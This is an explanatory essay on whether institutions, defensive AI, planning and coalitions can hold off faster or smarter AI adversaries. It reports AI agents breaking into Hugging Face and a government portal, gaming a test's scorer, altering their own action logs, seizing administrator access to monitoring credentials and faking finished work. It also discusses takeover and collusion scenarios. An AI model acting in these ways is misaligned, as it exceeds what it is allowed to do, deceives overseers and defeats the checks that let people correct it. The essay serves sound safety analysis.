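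Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, who works on AI risk, calls this overstated and points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. His objection fits the history, since China could buy a battleship much faster than it could reform its navy.

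### Whether a defender could trust its own AI

Menelik's rifles had no goals of their own and couldn't side with Italy, but an AI used for defense might side with the attacker. If only another superintelligence could hold off a misaligned one, people would have to know that the defending one was aligned, and if they could make sure of that, they might have avoided the problem in the first place. A defensive AI with bad goals could leave some faults unrepaired or add new ones, and the people depending on it might not notice.

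The worry also applies to AI systems weaker than a superintelligence. The article on Project Glasswing also describes a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, which found that agents running inside four leading companies could take small unauthorised actions and falsify their work. One agent built a fake version of a web app and submitted a screenshot of it as proof that it had finished the real job.

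A common reply is that defenders may not need their most capable AI. A weaker system is less able to carry out an elaborate deception, and a specialised one may have little information about anything beyond its task. Cisco has released open models called Antares that only look for faults in code. People can also check some of an AI's work without trusting it. If it reports a fault, engineers can run its demonstration and see whether the program crashes. Chulalongkorn did something similar when he needed foreign expertise and hired a Belgian, who had little reason to serve France or Britain.

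This reply is stronger for finding faults than for repairing them, because a hidden weakness in a repair is harder to see than a crash. It also depends on a modest system being able to protect against a very strong one. That is plausible for a well-built lock, which a person can close without being cleverer than the burglar, but much less plausible when the defender has to recognise a new kind of attack. Repaired software also would not stop an AI that talked an employee into giving it a password.

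## Law-making and institutions against faster adversaries

Organisations often take days or weeks to install a software patch, and governments take years to pass a law. Whether they can still respond to an AI that can break into a company within days depends on which part of their response is slow and whether people can do that part in advance.

### Four steps in a response

An institution under attack has to notice the attack (detection), work out who is behind it (attribution), choose a response (decision) and carry it out (execution). If these steps happen in sequence, the response time is their sum, and the slowest step limits how much speeding up the others can help. Suppose detection takes 30 days, attribution 2, decision 7 and execution 1, for a total of 40. If the institution cut the last three steps to nothing, it would still need 30 days, but if it only halved detection, it would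 need 25.

Engineers call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* gives an example from inside the company, where AI began writing code so quickly that human review became the bottleneck.

### The Medicare portal

In 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health system, and most of the delay in responding came before the government knew about the breach. OpenAI had asked the agent, which it was using internally, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent broke into the portal, run by the agency Services Australia, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from government emails and text messages.

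| Step | Completed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI notices the breach in its records | By 12 August | About 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 29 days |
| Staff open the email | 11 September | 1.5 days |
| Staff confirm the fault and shut the portal | 15 September | 4 days |

The government's part took less than six of about 88 days. Even if Services Australia had opened the email at once and shut the portal a minute later, the response would have taken 83 days. But the agency was not quick. Its staff checked the inbox only once a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

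OpenAI has since worked on the slowest step. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors its models live during tests, with an alarm for unexpected use of the internet. He said this had allowed OpenAI to tell the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that the Australian government said in November it would require AI companies to report such incidents immediately. The legislation, due in 2027, can speed up reporting only after a company has noticed a breach.

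### The attack on Hugging Face

According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July 2026, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. He counts about 17,600 recorded actions in a campaign that began on 9 July, which would average one every 25 seconds over five days. By the end, the agents had run their own code on 41 production servers.

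Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing who was behind it. It disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to trace the attack to its own agents on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face contained it.

Finding out what the agents wanted took longer still. In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had been looking for the answers to a test of hacking ability. In an independent analysis published on 26 August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that the agents could already produce answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked so they could fool it. A regulator who wrote a rule in July would have based it on the wrong motive.

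OpenAI's most damaging failure was in deciding how to respond to warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face's production systems. Staff traced the alert to agents moving through OpenAI's network, and those on call decided not to stop the evaluation. A month earlier, another team had seen agents using the internet without permission. A faster alert would have made little difference, because the staff who saw this one thought it could wait.

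An AI can also delay detection. The agents altered records of their own actions to mislead the scoring system. In October, METR and Redwood reported a weakness at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the repairs.

### OpenAI's pauses

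OpenAI also announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI ended its September pause and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts the length at 11 days, so the pause began about 20 September. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before resuming training.

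So a company can stop quickly once its managers want to. But OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened, and no rival had to stop in the meantime. Anthropic argues that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who judges whether those conditions are met, but OpenAI decided all of this for itself.

### How long AI laws take

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force 40 months later, in August 2024. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began in August 2026. Duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start that month too, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. It did so partly because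 the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply weren't ready.

Part of this delay is deliberate, because companies need time to prepare and a rushed law may be a bad one. But the technology changed while lawmakers were working. The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and negotiators added them after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The finished Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the main attacker at Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

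American states have moved faster. Illinois has taken up a measure on advanced AI, SB 315, and New York has enacted the RAISE Act, which covers developers of the most advanced models. New York's legislature passed the act in June 2025, the governor signed it that December, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident once they have established that one occurred. A similar deadline in the Medicare breach would have cut OpenAI's 29-day wait to 3 days and the whole response from about 88 days to 62. It would not have changed the 54 days before OpenAI noticed.

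### What a doubling every four months means

Anthropic says that the length of the tasks AI can reliably complete on its own has been doubling about every four months, whereas it used to double every seven. At the faster rate, task length would have grown 64-fold between August 2024, when the AI Act entered into force, and August 2026, when enforcement of its rules on general-purpose models began. At the older rate, it would have grown elevenfold.

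The figure comes from METR's "time horizon" measure. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, usually by timing people, and then fits a curve that predicts an AI's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50 percent horizon is the length at which the curve predicts success half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks the AI can manage, not how long it can work alone. When an AI succeeds, it is typically several times faster than a person.

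"Reliably" overstates a 50 percent success rate, although Anthropic notes that the trend looks the same at 80 percent. Success also varies widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

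METR warns that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks it was using. In January METR (2026) had 228 tasks, of which only 31 were eight hours or longer. Claude Mythos Preview scored "at least" 16 hours, so the test can no longer reliably measure the most capable models. Most of the tasks are also tidy programming, machine learning or computer security problems. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) reports time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and using a computer. It puts one model's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

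METR has since tested models on much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities kept growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. When models designed new evaluations for METR, its staff found none of them useful. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

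In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam says he thinks the benchmark badly overstates what AI does at work. He says that the length of real tasks OpenAI's systems could complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would predict. Other evidence suggests that progress is speeding up. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so legislators could not check the estimate.

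A 64-fold increase in task length doesn't make an AI 64 times as dangerous, and Naam may be right that the gain in practical work is much smaller. But even with the elevenfold figure, a law's detailed description of the technology would be out of date before enforcement began. The AI Act partly allows for this. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, but the Commission can change that number without a new law.

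### Deciding in advance

Institutions can act very quickly if they already have the authority. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed within minutes and then largely recovered. One of the main markets involved, the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the share prices of large American companies, fell about 5 percent in four and a half minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At 2:45:28 p.m., the exchange's computers automatically stopped trading in it for five seconds. Selling then eased, buyers returned and prices stabilised.

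The halt is meant to stop a chain reaction. Many investors leave standing orders to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and those sales push the price lower and trigger more standing orders. FIA, a futures industry trade association, explains that the pause lets new orders arrive, so buyers can meet the waiting sellers before the price drops further.

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, said the pause ultimately led to the recovery. CME has an interest in saying so, and there is no way to test whether the market would have recovered without the halt. An advisory committee to the regulators agreed that the pause had worked well, but FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports the committee's concern that five seconds could be too short if real news was driving the fall. FIA adds that far fewer orders were waiting in the market afterwards than before. The halt covered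 only the futures. Some individual shares went on to trade for a penny, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

The halt could be so fast because the exchange's computers didn't have to identify who was responsible. Regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation of the crash, and American prosecutors didn't charge a trader in London with contributing to it until 2015. Hugging Face also cut off its attackers a week before anyone knew whose they were. When a safe response is the same whoever is responsible, defenders can act before finding out who that is.

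Market-wide circuit breakers follow the same principle. American stock exchanges now stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent, and again at 13 percent, and close for the day at 20 percent. A fixed threshold can be set at the wrong level. In 2010 the first market-wide halt required a 10 percent fall in a different index, the Dow Jones. The Dow fell about 9 percent at its worst, so the halt never took effect.

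#### Emergency powers

People, as well as machines, can be authorized in advance to act. On 11 September 2001, American air traffic managers ordered every civilian aircraft in the country to land less than an hour after the first hijacked plane hit the World Trade Center, and about 4,500 aircraft landed safely. The managers didn't wait for Congress or for a full account of the plot. The US Commerce Department likewise ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 far sooner than any legislature could have passed a law to do so.

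Such powers are easy to abuse, so some countries limit how long they last. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations without a vote. These lapse seven days after ministers put them before Parliament unless it approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can then make new ones. Egypt, which had weaker limits, declared a state of emergency after President Sadat's assassination in 1981 and kept renewing it until 2012.

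#### False alarms

An automatic halt will sometimes stop harmless activity, and dangerous events are usually rare enough that most alarms are false. Suppose a lab monitors 10,000 AI agent runs a day and one of them is dangerous. A monitor that catches 99 percent of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones will raise about 100 false alarms for every real one.

If a missed attack does 1,000 units of harm and a needless halt does 1 unit, halting automatically is well worth it, since it prevents 990 units of harm on average and causes 100. If each needless halt does 20 units of harm, automatic halting causes 2,000 units to prevent the same 990. The lab would then do better to stop only the suspicious run, which is less disruptive than stopping everything. Overly disruptive halts also tempt people to ignore alarms or switch the system off.

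In January 2016, China's stock market began using a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. The rule closed the market on its first day and again three days later, less than half an hour after opening. Regulators suspended it that evening. Many observers thought investors had made the falls worse by rushing to sell before a halt could trap them.

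The harm from a mistake also depends on what the system does. Exchanges can reopen after a needless pause, but nobody could have recalled the missiles if the Soviet Union had launched them automatically after the 1983 warning that Stanislav Petrov reported as a false alarm. Delegating authority in advance is therefore much safer for stopping things than for striking back.

At OpenAI in June, the people on call could apparently have stopped the evaluation, but they had to judge whether the alert was serious enough. A rule to end the evaluation whenever an agent was found outside its test environment would have removed the need for that judgement. It might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but it would also have interrupted research every time an agent strayed harmlessly. OpenAI hasn't said how often that happens, so it's hard to estimate how disruptive the rule would be.

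### Slow rules and slow reactions

Institutions lose to faster adversaries mainly when they wait for an attack before they start deliberating. No parliament or regulator could have met, identified the attacker and agreed on a response in the two days the agents spent in Hugging Face's production systems. Slow rule-making is much less of a handicap if the rules are in place before they are needed. The exchange could take any amount of time to design its trading halt, provided the halt was running by 6 May 2010. The ozone treaty took years but still came in time.

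However, a law that takes 64 months from proposal to enforcement, as the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models did, would be ready for a danger seven years away but not for one three years away. Nobody knows how long lawmakers have. They could shorten the wait by passing a broad power to halt dangerous systems early on and leaving an agency to set the technical thresholds, but this would give officials more discretion, which an industry or a government might misuse.

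A halt also works only if the AI cannot disable it. The trading programs of 2010 had no way to turn off the exchange's five-second pause. On 19 July 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI's agents escalated their access to administrator level on part of the company's cloud infrastructure. They could read stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

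## Whether a much smarter opponent defeats planning and cooperation

An AI that disables its own off switch has defeated one human defence. The usual reply to the organisation objection is that a much smarter AI could defeat all of them:

1. A plan works only if the opponent fails to anticipate it, a coalition only if the opponent can't split it, and a law only if the opponent can't evade it.
2. A sufficiently smarter opponent could anticipate the plan, split the coalition and evade the law.
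3. So planning, coalitions and law would not protect humans from such an opponent.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend a version of this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes them comparing a fight with superintelligence to "a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing down the firepower of a modern military." They expect a superintelligence to find strategies in areas of science that people haven't discovered, to think thousands of times faster than people and to copy itself within minutes. In *We'd Lose*, the online supplement to the book's sixth chapter, they call trying to counter, contain or keep up with such AIs "a dicey affair." The cavalry comparison is a reply to the objection about organisation, because cavalrymen could plan, obey orders and fight together, but that wouldn't have saved them from machine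 guns.

MIRI's *The Problem* argues that a superintelligence would not give people a fair fight. MIRI's researchers expect it to make itself "indispensable or undetectable" until it could win, and to prepare many takeover attempts at once, only one of which would have to work.

The first premise is too strong, because some plans work even if the opponent sees them coming. In chess, a king and queen beat a lone king however well the other side plays. A coalition that doesn't need every member can survive a few betrayals, and inspectors who control an AI's electricity may be able to stop it from evading a law. So anyone making the argument has to show that people would lack a position strong enough to beat a cleverer opponent.

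### Chess at odds

In odds chess, the stronger side starts without some of its pieces. Between two equal masters, an extra knight is normally enough to win, and a rook is worth more than a knight. The volunteer project Leela Chess Zero runs versions of its chess program that specialise in playing from these lost positions.

In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who works on the Leela Chess Zero project, describes the program's matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast-chess players. The project's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports slower games, and its *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) covers games in which the program gave up its queen and its opponent gave up a knight. In the table, "3 min + 2 s" means each player has three minutes for the game and gains two seconds per move.

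| Program gives up | Time limit | Human opponents | Program's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | A few minutes each | Nakamura | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | 3 min + 2 s | Nakamura | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, average rating 2714 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | 90 min + 30 s | 17 players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
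| Queen for a knight | 3 min + 1 s | Felix Xie, an international master | Won 32–25 |
| Queen for a knight | 3 min + 1 s | Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster rated over 2700 | Lost 14–20 |
| Queen | Even faster | Nakamura | Drew |

The program is evidently good enough to overcome a handicap that would be hopeless between equals. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that creating and maintaining tension matters much more than playing the objectively best moves, and that the program often accepts an even worse position to get winning chances. In Jerusalem it kept the board so complicated that people eventually overlooked something. Those who won did so by simplifying the position. By one computer measure of accuracy, nobody beat it with a score below 97 percent, and some players lost with scores as high as 92 percent.

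Time to think made a large difference. With a rook missing, the program performed like a player rated 2909 in the fast games and 2321 in the slow ones. That gap is nearly 600 points, and a player rated 600 points above an opponent normally scores about 97 percent. The program moved quickly even in the slow games, so nearly all the extra thinking time went to the humans. The comparison is rough, because there were only 31 slow games and most of the players in Jerusalem were young and probably better than their ratings. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow chess, a human rated about 2400 is an even match for the program when it gives up a rook, and a human rated about 2600 is an even match when it gives up a knight.

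Skill also has limits. No chess program can win with a lone king, because a lone king can't give checkmate. A superintelligence might well overcome people's factories, armies and power stations if they are like an extra rook, but it could not if they are like a full set of pieces against a lone king. Nobody knows how to convert an advantage in real-world resources into an equivalent advantage in chess pieces.

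Programs that play better than any human can still have weaknesses. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur at the board game Go, won 14 of 15 games against a program that was better than any professional. Researchers had trained a second program to find the first one's weaknesses by playing against early, weak versions of it and then stronger ones. The trick it found was simple enough for a person to learn. People might find similar weaknesses in a dangerous AI if they could safely test copies of it first, but they couldn't do this with an AI they had never seen.

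### What chess leaves out

MIRI quotes Stuart Russell, who calls the world "a larger chess board" on which machines may one day make better moves than people. MIRI thinks the real world would be harder for the weaker side than chess, because the world contains many more possible attacks. That is plausible, but the differences between chess and the world don't all favour the AI.

In chess, both players can see the whole board, but an AI might not know about a plan that people had kept on paper or a backup they had never connected to a network. But people would have a harder problem, since they might not know they had an opponent. Hidden cards didn't stop a program called Pluribus from beating professional poker players at six-player tables in 2019, and those players were playing by fixed rules and knew when the game had started.

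Chess pieces also move instantly, but building a factory or moving an army takes months. That gives people time to think, as the slow games in Jerusalem did. An AI would therefore do better to choose a fast conflict, such as one fought through computer networks.

In a real conflict, unlike in chess, third parties can join either side and the players can change the rules. Third parties help people if they unite, and help the AI if it can win some people over, as Cortés won over the Tlaxcalans. People could change the rules by cutting the electricity or making a type of AI illegal. An AI could also do things nobody had thought of as possible moves, as OpenAI's agents did when they tried to fool a test's scoring instead of passing it honestly.

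### Persuading and negotiating with people

To split a coalition, an AI has to change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments by the University of Oxford and AISI. The experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

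| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 to 14 |

All of the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Most later returned for coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching did not significantly improve their results.

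The AI seems to have had an advantage because it wrote more. Its average message was 294 words long and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell which were false. This is evidence that AI can beat experts by saying more, not that it understands people well enough to predict and exploit them.

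In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7.

But most of the effect on opinions faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, between 5 and 10 months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was the effect of AI or human persuaders on donations. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about matters in which they had little at stake, and nobody told them whether they were talking to an AI. An engineer guarding an off switch would have far more reason to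 be suspicious. The researchers note that experienced negotiators, or persuaders people already know and trust, might do better against AI.

Even a modest effect could break a coalition that needs every member. The earlier coalition of ten kingdoms barely held when each was 97 percent reliable. If an AI lowered each kingdom's reliability to 90 percent, the chance that the other nine all armed would fall to about 39 percent, below the 75 percent that each kingdom needs. Each kingdom would then have good reason to stay idle, even though most of its neighbours were still willing to fight.

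The game Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate alliances they are free to break, provides some evidence. In 2022 Cicero, a program from Meta, played 40 games in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than one game. Cicero was much weaker at language than the models of 2026, so its success suggests that human coalitions may not hold up against a much smarter AI, although the game is far simpler than real diplomacy.

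More recent experiments have mostly pitted AI models against each other. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues had models bargain as buyers and sellers. Some models got much better deals than others, and some overspent or accepted unreasonable terms. The same year, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT described a tournament in which entrants wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then held more than 180,000 negotiations. Warm negotiators did better overall, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share. These experiments suggest that the choice of negotiator matters, but they don't measure how much an AI would gain against a skilled human.

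According to bargaining theory, that gain is limited because people would refuse a deal worse for them than fighting. To push their share below that point, an AI would have to make them underestimate their own strength, perhaps with false claims like those that worked in the persuasion experiments.

### Limits on what intelligence can achieve

MIRI suggests picturing a superintelligence as at least a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people. In a week, each would do about 200 years' worth of thinking. MIRI concedes that they could not develop technology 10,000 times faster, because they would have to wait for tests.

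Suppose a new weapon would take people six years of thinking and four years of experiments. An AI that thought 10,000 times faster would still need the four years of experiments. But MIRI expects a fast thinker to work like the designers of space probes, who plan carefully and run many simulations because real tests are slow and expensive. If this let the AI skip nine-tenths of the experiments, it would have the weapon in about five months. Kraus agrees that such methods could save a lot of time but doubts that they would make inventions like microscopic self-replicating factories easy, especially for an AI only moderately better than people. Nobody has measured how many experiments a superintelligence could skip. Attacks on software need few physical experiments, so experiments would probably delay them less.

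Some outcomes may be impossible for anyone to predict. *The Power of Intelligence* argues that even unlimited thinking would not bring unlimited skill, because some things, such as the behaviour of a human brain, can be predicted only up to a point. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* describes similar arguments by Anderson (2010) and Lawrence (2016), who think the world's complexity limits prediction and therefore intelligence.

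Suppose a small error in a forecast doubles every day. It grows about a thousandfold in ten days, so measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only ten days. If politics is anything like this, an AI could not work out years in advance how a coalition would break up.

An AI might not need to predict what people will do in order to defeat their plans. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI points out that the hot gas in an experimental fusion reactor is extremely chaotic, yet fairly simple control systems keep it in place by reacting very quickly. An AI could likewise manage a crisis it hadn't foreseen by watching what people did and responding before they could do anything else. Limits on prediction therefore protect people better against a long secret plan than against an AI that is fast and well informed.

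People also start with nearly all the physical power. According to an article in Understanding AI, few if any robots can repair overhead power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. The essay *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that people understand the physics of energy so well that any power source a superintelligence built would probably be one they had at least considered. But knowing the possibilities is only a partial defence, since chess players know every legal move and still lose to stronger opponents.

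Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), co-founders of the AI company Mechanize, think the outwitting argument ignores the long period when AI would be powerful but not all-powerful. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they compare AI in this period to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't easily take over the world either. They expect people to be able to notice problems and correct them during this time. They also object that Yudkowsky and Soares offer almost no evidence that could prove their own claims wrong. Mechanize's work depends on AI progress, so its founders have an interest in this conclusion, but their point about the middle period is a good one.

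Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a story about dragons that grow up among people. However slowly the dragons mature, once grown "they will all look at each other and nod and then roast you." Barnett and colleagues answer that imaginary dragons are not evidence, and that AI models have become much easier to control because developers kept fixing their faults. The improvement is real, but the models that showed it were too weak to gain much by hiding their faults.

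The usefulness of the middle range depends on whether people notice failed attempts. If each takeover attempt has a 5 percent chance of success and failures go unnoticed, an AI that makes 20 independent attempts has about a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If people also have a 20 percent chance of catching each attempt and shutting the AI down for good, its chance of ever succeeding never exceeds 20 percent, however many attempts it makes one after another. MIRI's AI would avoid this limit by making all its attempts at once, though a larger operation would probably be easier to discover. Kraus suggests catching an AI earlier through measures such as tighter laboratory security and cheap AI models that constantly read its messages and memory.

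### Whether coordination is a human advantage

The organisation objection is based on the premise that humans are unusually good at cooperating, but copies of one AI might be better at it. They could have the same goals, start with the same knowledge and share whatever one of them learned, whereas human allies start out as strangers with rival interests.

Copies of an AI might even escape the prisoners' dilemma. If copies that reason in exactly the same way ran the two kingdoms in the earlier game, each could expect the other to make the same choice. Both would raise armies, because that is better for each than both staying idle. Copies with different instructions or experiences would be less likely to make the same choice. If an AI treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do, it should cooperate in this game when it thinks that likelihood is above 75 percent. Some philosophers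 reject this reasoning, because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's.

Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined* that AIs with merely human-like skills could overthrow humanity if there were enough of them, so superintelligence might not be necessary. But he asks readers to assume that the AIs would work together against people. *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined* objects that this assumes very smooth coordination across a huge population.

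Experiments with copies give mixed results. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had copies of the same model play a game in which one player could give up resources and another would receive twice as much. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became quite generous, but groups of GPT-4o did not. Both models are old, and the result shows only that copying a model doesn't guarantee cooperation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did act together on a large scale, though they were all working on the same evaluation. Agents instructed to get the best price for different customers, for example, would have opposing goals even if they were otherwise identical.

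Copies also share weaknesses, so a trick that fools one may fool them all. The Go players' trick, for example, would have worked against any copy of that program. A human alliance is slower and more quarrelsome, but its members are less likely to make the same mistake at the same time.

Other AIs might also side with people. Kraus notes that there could be billions of capable AI agents by the time anyone builds a superintelligence, and some might help to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to keep any of these agents loyal, so the agents could make deals with each other and leave people out. Kraus thinks alignment may be easier than that, and that even imperfect alignment might prevent widespread collusion. If most AIs are loyal, humans benefit from how easily copies of an AI cooperate.

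### The outwitting argument at each stage

Like the comparison with apes, the argument is weakest before anyone builds a superintelligence, when people can spend years on a plan and discuss it openly. But AI can already affect the outcome, because a company that opposed restrictions on AI could use persuasive models to argue against them. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that companies that build these models could influence a debate by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

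While a superintelligent AI is still weaker than humanity, humans are in a similar position to the chess players with an extra rook. People would probably do best with simple defences that don't depend on spotting every trick, such as keeping a power station's controls off the internet, and with rules that slow the AI down. Trusting the AI with their planning would be their worst mistake.

The argument is strongest when an AI already has more power than everyone else combined and wants something that people have. New plans and alliances are then unlikely to stop it, but that is almost true by definition. The disputed claim is that greater intelligence would bring an AI to this point before people could react. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sharp change, perhaps because they think AI will cross a threshold as early humans did. Barnett and colleagues expect a long transition. The chess results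 and persuasion experiments can't settle this, because the researchers decided what resources each side had.

People may be able to influence how long the middle period lasts. The reader of Understanding AI who expected robots to soon take over repairing power lines and servers also suggested banning such robots, so that computers would still need people to maintain them. A ban would preserve some human leverage even against an AI that was far better at planning. It would also mean giving up valuable machines, and every country that could build them would have to comply.
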